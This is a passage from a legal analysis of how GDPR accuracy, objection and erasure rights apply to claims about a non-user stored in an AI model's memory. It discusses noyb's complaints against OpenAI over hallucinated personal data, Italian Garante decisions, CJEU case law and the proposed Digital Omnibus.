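Memory exists to improve later answers as well as to record what users say, so it matters whether Ben took the money. The provider might reply that any faithful note of what Anna said is accurate. That is a good description of the chat log, which she may want to reread, but in October the model may treat the theft as a fact as certain as the city she lives in. A note that presents the theft as Anna's belief avoids most of this problem, because her belief is relevant to advising her even if she is wrong.

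### An accurate record of a false accusation

The ICO accepts that a recorded opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it, or even because it later turns out to be wrong. But the record should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is. The sentence that begins "In March, the user said" meets this standard as a record of what Anna thinks, but "Ben stole money" does not.

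Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, matters more for ChatGPT but is less helpful to Ben. In its FAQ answer on incorrect data, it limits correction to data that are "factually inaccurate", such as a wrong address, where the error is easy to prove. It adds that a controller does not have to change or erase a third party's opinion, such as a witness statement about a car crash or alleged bullying. The controller can instead add a statement from the person who disagrees.

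Article 16 does not require an error to be easy to prove. The examples also don't clearly separate opinion from fact. A witness who reports that a driver went through a red light is either right or wrong, and so is Anna when she reports a theft. A better reason to leave witness statements alone is that they are useful only if they preserve what the witness said. That reason applies to Anna's own messages in the chat log, but not to a note that a model wrote in different words.

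The ICO also tells law enforcement bodies that they can keep accurate records of allegations, even unfounded ones, "in circumstances such as policing". Police need to know who accused whom to investigate. An assistant provider is not investigating Ben, so it needs some other reason to keep the record. The rules on objection and erasure determine whether it has one, since accuracy alone does not justify keeping a record.

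An accurate record may also need an addition when new facts emerge. In one of the ICO's examples, a doctor makes a diagnosis that later proves wrong, and the patient's file should show both the diagnosis and the final findings. In another, a tribunal reinstates an employee dismissed for alleged misconduct. The employer may keep the record of the dismissal but should add the tribunal's decision. Similarly, if Anna later found the missing money in a drawer, a note about her suspicion should include that fact.

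The duty to keep data up to date matters for the claim about Ben's drinking. If Ben stopped drinking in May, "Ben is an alcoholic" may be wrong by October, but "Anna said in March that Ben drank" would still be correct.

### Correcting an inference

Lawyers disagree about whether an inference such as "Ben is probably dishonest" can be inaccurate. IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions* reports that some think only proven facts can be accurate or inaccurate. It rejects this view and argues that the accuracy principle does, and should, cover opinions and inferences. Nowak supports the article's position in part, because the CJEU accepted that the examiner's comments could need checking for accuracy. But the error the court described was that the comments might not record what the examiner thought, and it did not suggest that a candidate could have a harsh but honest assessment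 changed.

The provider has less protection when its own model drew the inference. Anna accused Ben of one theft, so a note saying she called him dishonest in general would be inaccurate. The provider also cannot easily rely on the Irish guidance about third parties' opinions, because the opinion came from its own software.

Ben can also dispute the facts behind the inference. Under a UK rule reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, when the regulator orders a company to rectify or erase inaccurate data, it may extend the order to any opinion that appears to be based on those data. If the theft never happened, the regulator could therefore deal with "Ben is probably dishonest" in the same order. The GDPR has no such explicit rule, but it would be strange to correct the claim about the theft and leave a conclusion based only on that claim, even one qualified with "probably".

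To correct a disputed claim, the provider has to know which notes came from which claims. It also has to stop the error from coming back. If a background process regularly rebuilds the assistant's description of Anna from her old chats, it may reread the March chat and reproduce the sentence Ben had corrected.

### Who has to prove what?

The GDPR makes the controller responsible for showing that it complies with the accuracy principle. Taken literally, this would require the provider to prove that Ben stole the money or stop storing the claim as fact. The provider cannot prove this, so any accused person could remove such a claim by denying it. The opposite rule would require Ben to prove that he did not take the money, which an accused person can seldom do.

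The ICO takes a middle position. The company should take reasonable steps to check the data and consider the person's arguments and evidence, with more effort for data used in significant decisions than in trivial ones. By this standard, a note that might affect an email about a deposit needs less checking than one an agent could send to a landlord.

The CJEU has addressed the burden of proof most directly in TU and RE v Google, a case about search engines. Its press release, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), describes two managers of a group of investment companies who wanted Google to remove articles critical of the group from search results for their names. According to Courthouse News, the publisher had been accused of running negative stories and asking their subjects for money to take them down. Google refused to remove the links, arguing that the information could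 be relevant and that it had no duty to investigate whether the allegations were true.

The court held that the person making the request must show that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. Euronews (2022) reported that requesters need to provide only the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them and don't have to win a case against the publisher first. If the evidence is relevant and sufficient, Google must remove the link.

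According to Ulgen's *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)* (2023), Google does not have to investigate the facts or question the publisher. But it must display a warning if it learns of court proceedings about the information. Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022), an analysis on a barristers' blog, describes the ruling as an attempt to avoid burdening either side unreasonably.

Under this rule, Ben could not have the accusation of theft removed just by denying it. He might succeed with a bank statement showing that Anna had moved the money herself, or a text message in which she apologised for accusing him. Disproving a drinking problem would be harder, and he might have to send medical records to a company he didn't want to have any information about his health.

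But the rule does not fit private memory very well. The court was weighing the managers' rights against the public's interest in finding published articles, and the public has no interest in reading the note about Ben. Anna does have an interest in keeping what she said, but rewording the note would leave her chat intact, much as removing a search result leaves the article online. The provider's model also wrote the note itself, whereas Google linked to articles it had not written. And the managers could read what they were challenging, while Ben's access request may have gotten him only part of the text, or nothing.

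Anyone who searched for the managers' names could find the articles, but a note in Anna's memory normally affects only the answers she gets. This helps the provider, because removing the note on weak evidence is less urgent.

A sensible approach would divide the burden of proof. The provider would have to show that the note accurately records what Anna said, when she said it and how sure she was, because the provider has the chat and Ben may not. Ben would have to bring evidence that Anna was wrong. He could get an overstated note reworded without proving his innocence, but he would need proof to have the accusation itself treated as false. No court has yet applied the Google ruling to an assistant's memory, so this is only one way to adapt it.

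### While the provider is checking

If Ben disputes the note's accuracy, Article 18 lets him demand that the provider restrict use of the note while checking it. The ICO recommends restricting use even if the person hasn't asked. The provider can keep storing the note, but can otherwise use it only with Ben's consent or on a few specific grounds, such as a legal claim or the protection of another person's rights.

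In practice, the note would stay on the server, but the software would not put it in the model's context. The software would also have to withhold the relevant parts of the March chat, or the assistant could find the accusation there with an ordinary search.

This remedy would help Ben if he is innocent, since Anna's October email about the deposit would no longer depend on an unproven theft. But it could endanger Anna if he was violent, because the assistant might no longer take the violence into account when she asks whether to meet him. The exception for another person's rights could allow the provider to keep using a warning about violence, but only if the provider recognised the danger from Anna's chats.

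Article 18 is also written as if the provider will eventually find out whether the data are accurate, which it never will for many private accusations. The restriction presumably ends once the provider has made a reasonable effort to find out, and the provider must tell Ben before lifting it. If the accuracy is still in doubt at that point, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

If the provider keeps the note, Ben can still ask it to add his side. Article 16 allows a person to complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement, if the purpose of the processing calls for it. The ICO also considers it good practice to record that the person disputes the data, and why, even when the company is satisfied that the data are accurate. The addition might read, "Ben denies taking the money and says he paid his share of the rent with it."

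Such a statement has an effect only if the model receives it together with the accusation. If Ben's letter stayed in the provider's complaints department, it would not affect Anna's next email. Source attribution (storing who made a claim and when) would make it easier to keep both accounts in one note.

Anna might not welcome the addition. She could find Ben's words in her assistant's memory and realise that he knows about her chats. If he had been violent, the addition would let him send her a message through software she uses for private advice. A short label such as "disputed" would keep his words out, but it might still reveal that he had complained.

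Anna may have to be told about the correction in any case. A controller that corrects personal data must inform everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The ICO defines recipients to include individuals, so Anna is arguably one if the assistant repeated the note in an answer to her. If an agent had sent the accusation to her landlord, he would also be a recipient, and telling him about the correction might help Ben more than changing the note.

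### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints that apply the accuracy principle to ChatGPT. Both are about false information that the model produced by itself.

noyb filed the earlier complaint with Austria's data protection authority on 29 April 2024, for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him when it could have answered that it didn't know.

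Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company replied that it could not correct it. It could block certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by filtering out all information about him. OpenAI also argued that factual accuracy in language models was still "an area of active research". When Schrems asked what data it had about him, OpenAI did not disclose the data, their sources or their recipients.

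noyb's answer was that a company cannot use a system to generate data about people if the system can't meet the legal requirements. It asked the Austrian authority to investigate, order OpenAI to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

The Austrian authority first tried to settle the dispute. noyb's timeline of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply in June 2024, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission. It was still pending in the autumn of 2026, almost two and a half years after it began, according to noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*.

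The other complaint concerns a far more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It said the crime took place in Trondheim in December 2020 and that he was sentenced to 21 years in prison. In its complaint to Norway's data protection authority, noyb (2025) points out that Holmen does have three sons, that Trondheim is his hometown, and that the age gap in the answer was very close to the real one.

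Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". OpenAI's published terms warn that output may not always be accurate and may not reflect real people or facts. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the company cannot comply with the accuracy principle. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT’s defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes a noyb lawyer as saying that a "tiny disclaimer" is not enough. The ChatGPT taskforce had already found, Silicon Republic reported, that warnings help users avoid misunderstanding the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

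By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story about Holmen, according to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. noyb nevertheless asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, because the original conversation still existed, and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data during the investigation, and for a fine. The complaint relies only on the accuracy principle in Article 5, not on the right to rectification in Article 16.

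noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company to keep the case in Norway. It argued that the decisions about the model were made in the United States and that the Dublin office mainly did sales. This did not work, and by June 2025 the Irish commission was in charge. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending. No authority has therefore decided in either case whether OpenAI broke the accuracy principle.

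### What carries over to Anna's claims

OpenAI's main defence against Schrems was that a language model doesn't look up a birth date in a table that someone could edit. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, October 2026) explains that a model's errors about people are newly generated, not copied from incorrect training data. According to *Generative AI and data protection* (Ruschemeier, 2025), the model also calculates each answer afresh, so correcting one wrong answer does not correct the next. Ruschemeier concludes that the right to rectification exists in law but is unenforceable in practice for such models.

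This defence is much weaker for memory. The note about Ben is text in a particular account, and the provider's software can edit it. Anna may be able to correct it herself. If the assistant builds its answers from old chats without keeping a separate note, correction is harder, but the provider can still control which chats it uses. The technical problem arises again only if a model has also learned the accusation during training.

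OpenAI's fallback does not suit memory either. According to Global Relay, the taskforce noted that the company steers people from rectification towards erasure when correction is technically too complex. OpenAI has a form for such removal requests. Anna's assistant could change its note to say that she suspected Ben of theft, rather than stating the theft as fact or deleting everything about him.

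The argument about disclaimers also applies here. A line under the chat window warning that the assistant can make mistakes wouldn't tell Anna that this email rests on a suspicion she had in March. Ruschemeier also doubts that such warnings work, because people tend to trust automated output. A regulator that rejected the disclaimer in Holmen's case would have little reason to accept one for a note that presents an accusation as fact.

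The comparison is weakest on proof. Schrems can prove his date of birth with a passport, and nobody who knows about the events claims that Holmen killed his sons. In Ben's case, a woman says he stole from her, and she may be right. So even if noyb won completely, it would remain unclear what a provider must do when it can easily correct a claim but can't find out whether the claim is false.

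## May the provider keep a claim when the person objects?

Ben may never be able to prove that Anna's claims about him are false, but he doesn't always have to. The GDPR requires a legal ground for storing any personal data, even accurate data. If the provider has one, Ben can still object, and the provider must then meet a higher standard to keep storing the data.

### The legal ground

OpenAI justifies processing data for memory partly by its contract with the user and partly by legitimate interests, such as giving the user a better experience. The contract can justify processing Anna's data but not Ben's, since Article 6(1)(b) covers only contracts with the data subject. Ben has not consented either. OpenAI may also process data to protect someone's vital interests or because a law requires it, but neither ground justifies keeping a note about an old quarrel in Anna's account, so OpenAI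 must rely on legitimate interests to keep it.

Under Article 6(1)(f), the provider must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and Ben's interests must not outweigh it. These conditions apply separately to each use of the claim, so the provider might be allowed to use the claim to answer Anna's question about Ben but not to train a model.

A legitimate interest is usually easy to find. It can belong to someone other than the controller, so the provider can point to Anna's interest in good advice as well as its own interest in selling a useful product.

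It is harder for the provider to show that keeping the claim is necessary. The model has to process Anna's March message to answer it, and the provider has to store the chat so that she can reread it. But a note that Ben drinks is hardly needed in October, when she wants help with an email about the deposit. The suspected theft may be relevant, but the note "Ben stole from the user" isn't necessary, because "Anna suspected in March that Ben had stolen money from her" would be just as useful and would harm him less. Ben can therefore challenge the wording under Article 6 as well as under the rules on accuracy.

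The balance depends on how sensitive the claim is, what the provider does with it, and what Ben could reasonably expect. He could expect Anna to discuss the breakup with friends and perhaps with an assistant, but he would be less likely to expect a company's software to summarize his failings and keep the summary for years.

The CJEU repeated in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) that processing accurate data, even if lawful at first, can become unlawful over time once the data are no longer necessary. The note about the theft may be useful while Anna and Ben are arguing over the deposit, but probably won't be five years later.

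### Ben's drinking and Article 9

Legitimate interests are not enough to justify keeping the claim that Ben drinks. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its own exceptions applies, and neither legitimate interests nor a user's need for advice is among them. An exception could apply if Ben had written publicly about his drinking, or if Anna needed the information for a legal claim. None of the exceptions fits an ordinary conversation about a breakup well. Taken literally, Article 9 would stop an assistant from helping anyone whose problem involves another person's illness.

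The CJEU faced a similar difficulty with search engines in GC and Others. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One was a mayor's former head of cabinet, shown in a satirical video montage about an alleged affair with him. Investigators had questioned another man about the funding of a political party, and his case had ended in a discharge. Google refused all four requests, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, closed their complaints.

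The CJEU rejected Google's argument that the special nature of a search engine should exempt it from the rules on sensitive data, because those rules apply to every controller. But it held that the rules bind a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means after someone makes a request. Google must then check whether the link is "strictly necessary" to protect the freedom of information of people who might search for it. Google cannot rely on consent, because someone who asks for a link to be removed is not consenting to it.

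This solution doesn't explain what made the processing lawful before the request. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that nobody had ever established which Article 9 exception Google was using. An assistant provider has the same problem with everything its users write about other people's health.

The provider could argue that it too should have to act only on request, since it can't know in advance what Anna will type. This is convincing for her own messages, and the provider might be her processor when it simply stores them. The argument is less convincing for the memory note, because the provider's model wrote it and the provider could have prevented that. In Russmedia, the CJEU also required checks before any request, although that case involved publication.

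Once Ben makes a request, the provider has a weaker case than Google because it cannot rely on the public's freedom of information. The provider should probably delete the part about his drinking unless the note is needed for a legal claim or another exception applies. If Ben becomes violent when drunk, Anna would lose part of a useful warning, but a note that "Anna said Ben pushed her" would keep most of it without any health data.

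### The alleged theft and Article 10

Article 10 covers data about criminal convictions and offences. A private company may process this data only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. If "Ben stole from the user" falls under Article 10, the provider cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to keep it.

In GC and Others, the CJEU held that information about legal proceedings is offence data even if the proceedings never establish that the person committed the offence. The ruling therefore protected the man in the party funding case despite his discharge. But it was about investigations and trials, and Anna never went to the police. The court did not decide whether a purely private accusation counts as offence data.

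There are good reasons to include it. Article 10 mentions offences as well as convictions, and theft is an offence even if nobody reports it. It would also be odd if Ben had less protection because Anna's suspicion was too weak to take to the police. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 avoids this problem by expressly including alleged offences.

However, a broad reading would affect much more than AI assistants. If a customer wrote to a shop that the courier had stolen a parcel, the shop would need specific legal authority to keep the letter. A court might avoid this by limiting Article 10 to accusations with some connection to official proceedings. It could also accept the broad reading and rely on national laws to permit ordinary uses such as handling legal claims, but the answer would then vary between countries.

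Under the broad reading, Ben would also benefit if he were violent, because assault is an offence too. The provider would then need legal authority even for a carefully worded warning about him. This is a strong practical argument against applying Article 10 to everything people say in private, but a provider that wants certainty now can't rely on it. The safest course is to keep accusations of crime out of memory unless there is a specific reason to remember them, such as the user's safety.

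### What changes when Ben objects

Article 21 lets Ben object to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons that relate to his own situation. He might explain that he is in treatment, or that Anna's agent sends emails to people they both know. He does not have to prove that Anna is wrong, so objecting is easier for him than disputing the claim's accuracy, which would probably require evidence against the accusation.

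Once Ben objects, the provider must stop keeping the claim unless it "demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds" that override his interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Before the objection, it could keep the claim unless Ben's interests outweighed those on the other side. Now those interests must outweigh his, so if the two sides are equally strong, Ben prevails. Protecting Anna from violence would be a compelling reason to keep an accusation, but slightly improving an email about a deposit would not.

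A provider cannot avoid this by claiming that it processes the note under its contract with Anna. The right to object does not extend to processing on that ground, but the ground does not cover Ben's data because he is not a party to the contract. While the provider considers his objection, Ben can also demand under Article 18 that it suspend most uses of the note.

The exception for legal claims does not specify whose claims it protects. If Anna has asked the assistant how to apply for a protective order, the provider has a good argument for keeping her account of the violence. If she has only complained about Ben, the provider would have to speculate that she will sue him. Almost any quarrel could lead to a lawsuit, so that possibility alone should not justify keeping the complaint.

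### When the provider must delete

A person objects to stop the provider from using their data, whereas Article 17 requires the provider to delete data on certain grounds. Three of these grounds could help Ben: the provider no longer needs the claim, his objection has succeeded, or the processing was unlawful from the start. He could rely on unlawful processing to have the note about his drinking deleted, even if Anna described him accurately.

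The right has exceptions, including for processing necessary for freedom of expression and information or for legal claims. In GC and Others, the CJEU read the first exception as requiring a balance between the person's privacy and the public's access to information. A private chat contributes nothing to public debate, but Anna has her own freedom of expression, and EU law also protects her private life and correspondence.

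These rights protect Anna's chat much better than they protect the note. She wrote the messages, so deleting them would destroy her own words and perhaps her only dated record of what happened. She did not write the note, "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user", so deleting it would take away some convenience but nothing she had expressed.

Ben should therefore have a better chance of getting the note deleted than the chat. If the provider also keeps the relevant passage of the March chat out of the model's context, as it would during a restriction, he has less reason to demand that the passage be deleted.

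### If Ben was violent

Suppose Anna told the assistant in March that Ben had pushed her against a wall, and that this is true. Ben now objects to everything the provider holds about him. He writes that the relationship is over and that the accusation is upsetting.

Anna's safety gives the provider a compelling reason to keep her messages and a short, attributed note about the violence. If she is preparing a court application, the exception for legal claims also supports keeping them. Even if Article 10 applies, national law may permit processing for that purpose.

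Ben's objection should still succeed in part. The provider may keep the information that protects Anna, but it should not train future models on the accusation, because that does nothing for her safety. For the same reason, it should not use the claim to suggest conversation topics, which OpenAI lists among its uses of memory. The provider should also delete the diagnosis of alcoholism unless Anna needs it for her case.

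### If Anna is harassing Ben

Now suppose that Ben did nothing wrong, and that every week Anna asks the assistant to analyse his character and sends the results to his family and employer. Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend did something similar with ChatGPT.

Anna has no legitimate interest in harassing Ben that the provider could rely on. The provider has a general interest in serving its customers, but this can hardly justify helping one of them hurt someone else. After Ben objects, the provider should keep the accusations out of future answers and stop producing assessments of him.

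But like Jane Doe, Ben may want the chats preserved as evidence, and he can ask for restriction instead of erasure. The provider would then need to set a copy aside in case Anna deletes the chats herself.

The provider usually can't tell from what Anna says which of these two situations it is in, but it can sometimes see what she does with the claims. Keeping a note that warns only Anna does relatively little harm to Ben if he is innocent, while removing it could put a real victim in danger. If she has the assistant write to dozens of people about him, the risk to Ben is much greater, and there is evidence of it in her user account.

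This is only a rough guide, because victims also tell other people what happened. Anna might use the assistant to write to the police, a lawyer or her sister. The provider would have to consider who receives the messages and why, as well as how many there are. Even so, this is more realistic than asking its staff to decide who is telling the truth about an incident nobody else saw.

### OpenAI's removal form

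OpenAI has a procedure for people who want information about themselves removed, explained in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Anyone can use it, with or without an account, and a legally authorised representative can apply for them. The person chooses "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" in the company's privacy portal and supplies:

- the personal details that appear in the responses
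- links to specific chats that contain them
- detailed reasons for removal
- proof of identity and a contact email address

OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Its factors include whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, and how it affects the person's life. A separate factor covers convictions, allegations and misconduct, including whether the information reflects the outcome of any proceedings.

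Most of these factors closely resemble those that the CJEU uses for search engines. They suit the problem the form addresses, since OpenAI says ChatGPT may give personal information about people who appear repeatedly on the public internet or whom it finds through a web search. A local politician could use the form if ChatGPT's answers to strangers kept including an old investigation that had ended without charges.

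The form works badly for a claim in Anna's memory because Ben would have to complain about an answer he has never seen. He can't supply a link to her private chat unless she or someone else has shared it. He also can't create an example by asking ChatGPT about himself from his own account, because the answer won't draw on her memory.

Filtering Ben's name or other words out of responses would not solve the problem, because the note would stay in the context and could still influence the answer. It could make Anna's October email colder even if the email never mentioned drinking or theft. To help Ben, OpenAI would have to delete the note or stop the software from retrieving it.

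OpenAI also assesses accuracy from the material that the applicant sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". This is understandable, but most accusations between former partners are disputed. The published factors include the public's interest in the information but not an individual user's need to keep it. If Ben was violent, Anna's safety is the most important consideration, but the procedure gives OpenAI's reviewers no obvious way to consider it.

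Ben would do better to send a general objection through the portal or by email, identifying Anna's account and asking OpenAI to stop using the stored claims. OpenAI's European policy recognises a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and that right is not limited to what appears in responses. OpenAI keeps a record of erasure requests to show that it has complied with them, so even a successful request would leave the company with at least some information about him.

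Claude and Gemini differ mainly in what they save to memory. If Anthropic's limits on what Claude stores cover claims about other people, they reduce the company's problems under Articles 9 and 10. Google is more permissive about sensitive information, so it has a greater need for an Article 9 exception. The person could still object to either company keeping the old chats.

### When a court orders the provider to keep everything

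A lawsuit may prevent a provider from deleting Anna's claims, even if the provider wants to delete them and the lawsuit has nothing to do with her or Ben. The provider may be under a litigation hold, which is a duty to preserve material that might be evidence. In May 2025, in copyright litigation against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had chosen to delete. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

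The plaintiffs, who include news organisations and authors, also wanted to examine the logs. OpenAI first offered a sample of 20 million conversations, then tried to hand over only those containing search terms related to the plaintiffs' works. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole anonymised sample.

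Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) describes three safeguards he considered sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a protective order limited who could see the logs. He also thought users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls had been secretly recorded, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

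That last argument applies to Anna but not to Ben, who disclosed nothing. The safeguards help them both, but Ben may be harder to protect. Software can remove Anna's name and email address, but a long account of "my ex, who runs the bakery opposite the station" could still identify Ben to a reader who knows the town.

The GDPR lets a provider refuse erasure to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law, so OpenAI could not use this exception for an American court order. Its better argument is the exception for legal claims, since it needs evidence to defend itself in the copyright case. Wang found that even conversations that did not reproduce the plaintiffs' works could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, and that could include a chat about Ben and a deposit.

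A litigation hold gives OpenAI a reason to preserve the chat, but Ben's objection should still stop OpenAI from using it in Anna's next email or to train a model. OpenAI could move the preserved copy to a separate system that its assistant cannot search. OpenAI's policy allows it to keep data as long as a legal duty lasts, so Ben may have to wait until the lawsuit ends for the chat to be deleted, and OpenAI should at least tell him why.

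### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, making explicit that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, presented this as a clarification. In remarks reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, he pointed out that the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interests for AI, subject to conditions, in a December 2024 opinion.

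The right to object may matter more to Ben. A paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, describes an unconditional right to object among the Commission's proposed safeguards. Ben would not have to give a reason, and the provider could not refuse by citing compelling grounds to continue. This makes sense for training, where no user depends on one particular record. But when applied to an assistant's memory, it could let a violent Ben remove a warning that Anna needs. Since the proposal covers operating AI as well as developing it, lawmakers should decide whether they intend this result.

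The Commission also proposed a new exception in Article 9 for sensitive data in AI systems. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. The disproportionate effort condition could help a company with health information scattered through its training data, but it would be much less useful for a note about Ben's drinking, which the provider can delete in seconds once he points it out.

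The member states opposed Article 88c in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the position they adopted on 21 October contains a similar rule, now numbered Article 88 bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the rule as covering both the development and the operation of AI. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that it keeps Article 6 as the legal basis and includes a right to object. The member states also want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so Ben would not lose his rights through a narrower definition.

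Campaigners see a much larger change. noyb's *KI* (September 2026), which discusses a leaked draft, argues that companies would no longer have to weigh people's interests case by case, and that the rule would reach people who, like Ben, had never been their customers. noyb also reports that Germany wanted to restrict the rights to information, rectification and erasure. Such restrictions would affect Ben more than a clearer statement of a legal ground that providers already use. But noyb is campaigning against the proposal, and the final rule could still require companies to weigh both sides' interests properly.

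None of this is law yet. The Council's position is only its starting point for negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission, and Cornelißen reports that Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Agreement within Parliament looked difficult. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the privacy rules, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the parliamentary camps still far apart in October. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a conflict within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

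## What have data protection authorities decided?

No data protection authority appears to have ruled on what an assistant's memory stores about a non-user. A general web search found no such ruling, but authorities settle many complaints without publishing anything. noyb's two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT are still pending. The closest decisions concern ChatGPT's use of personal data in training and in its answers, and apps that copy their users' address books.

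### Italy's 2023 order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions.

Several of these conditions were for people without accounts. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it processed personal data to train its models, and give non-users an easy way to object to that processing. If ChatGPT produced false information about someone, OpenAI had to let that person have it corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, the only one of these measures that could reach people who had no idea a chatbot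 company might have data about them.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy at the end of April, with a form that let anyone in Europe object to the use of their data for training. The company also offered to erase inaccurate information, which it said it could not yet correct.

The order supports Ben on the important point that a provider must build tools for people who are not its customers, and that a settings menu for account holders is not enough. But the Garante was concerned with training and with answers that any user might get, a year before ChatGPT had memory. Chiara (2025) recounts that during the investigation OpenAI named data from users and trainers as one of three sources for training, alongside public web pages and licensed material. The Garante did not ask what should happen to a private accusation in one user's account.

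After complaints about deepfakes, the Garante has since issued a warning directly to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to generate content from other people's voices or images (Garante Privacy, 2026). This is the closest it has come to telling Anna what she may enter about Ben, but the warning doesn't cover written claims.

### The €15 million fine and its annulment

The Italian investigation led to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which became public that December. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers. It found that OpenAI had:

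- started training its models without showing that it had identified a legal ground
- informed people inadequately about the processing
- failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante
- launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages
- not carried out the campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

The finding about the legal ground matters most to Ben because it also covered people who had never used ChatGPT. None of the violations involved inaccurate data or a refusal to correct it.

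OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision. Her reasons concern only which country's authority was responsible (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, a company that processes data across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as that establishment. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks earlier but did not decide the case until November.

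The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the Irish commission took over, and it had sent Ireland only its files on continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which advised that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the violations before it could say who was allowed to investigate them. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

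The judge accepted this argument, so she did not need to consider OpenAI's other nine. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), stress that she never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Ben can therefore no longer cite the fine as a valid finding that the training was unlawful, though the judgment did not find that it was lawful. The 2023 order was not part of the lawsuit.

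The judgment also affects which authority would handle a complaint from Ben. He can complain to the authority in his own country, but for ChatGPT that authority will normally have to work with the one in Dublin. An exception covers cases that substantially affect people in only one country. The judge held that it did not apply to the Italian case, which was about ChatGPT as a whole. Ben could argue that a note about one Dutchman in a Dutch woman's account is a local matter. But OpenAI designs memory for all its users, so a complaint about how the software writes such notes would soon involve people in other countries.

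### The Polish complaint

In August 2023 the security and privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's data protection authority about OpenAI. ChatGPT had made mistakes in a biography of him, and OpenAI had neither corrected them nor, he said, properly answered his request for access. His lawyer accused OpenAI of breaching the principles of lawfulness and fairness, among others (Gawronski 2023, *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*). The authority opened an investigation and told Reuters that the case involved "many provisions" of data protection law (*Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*).

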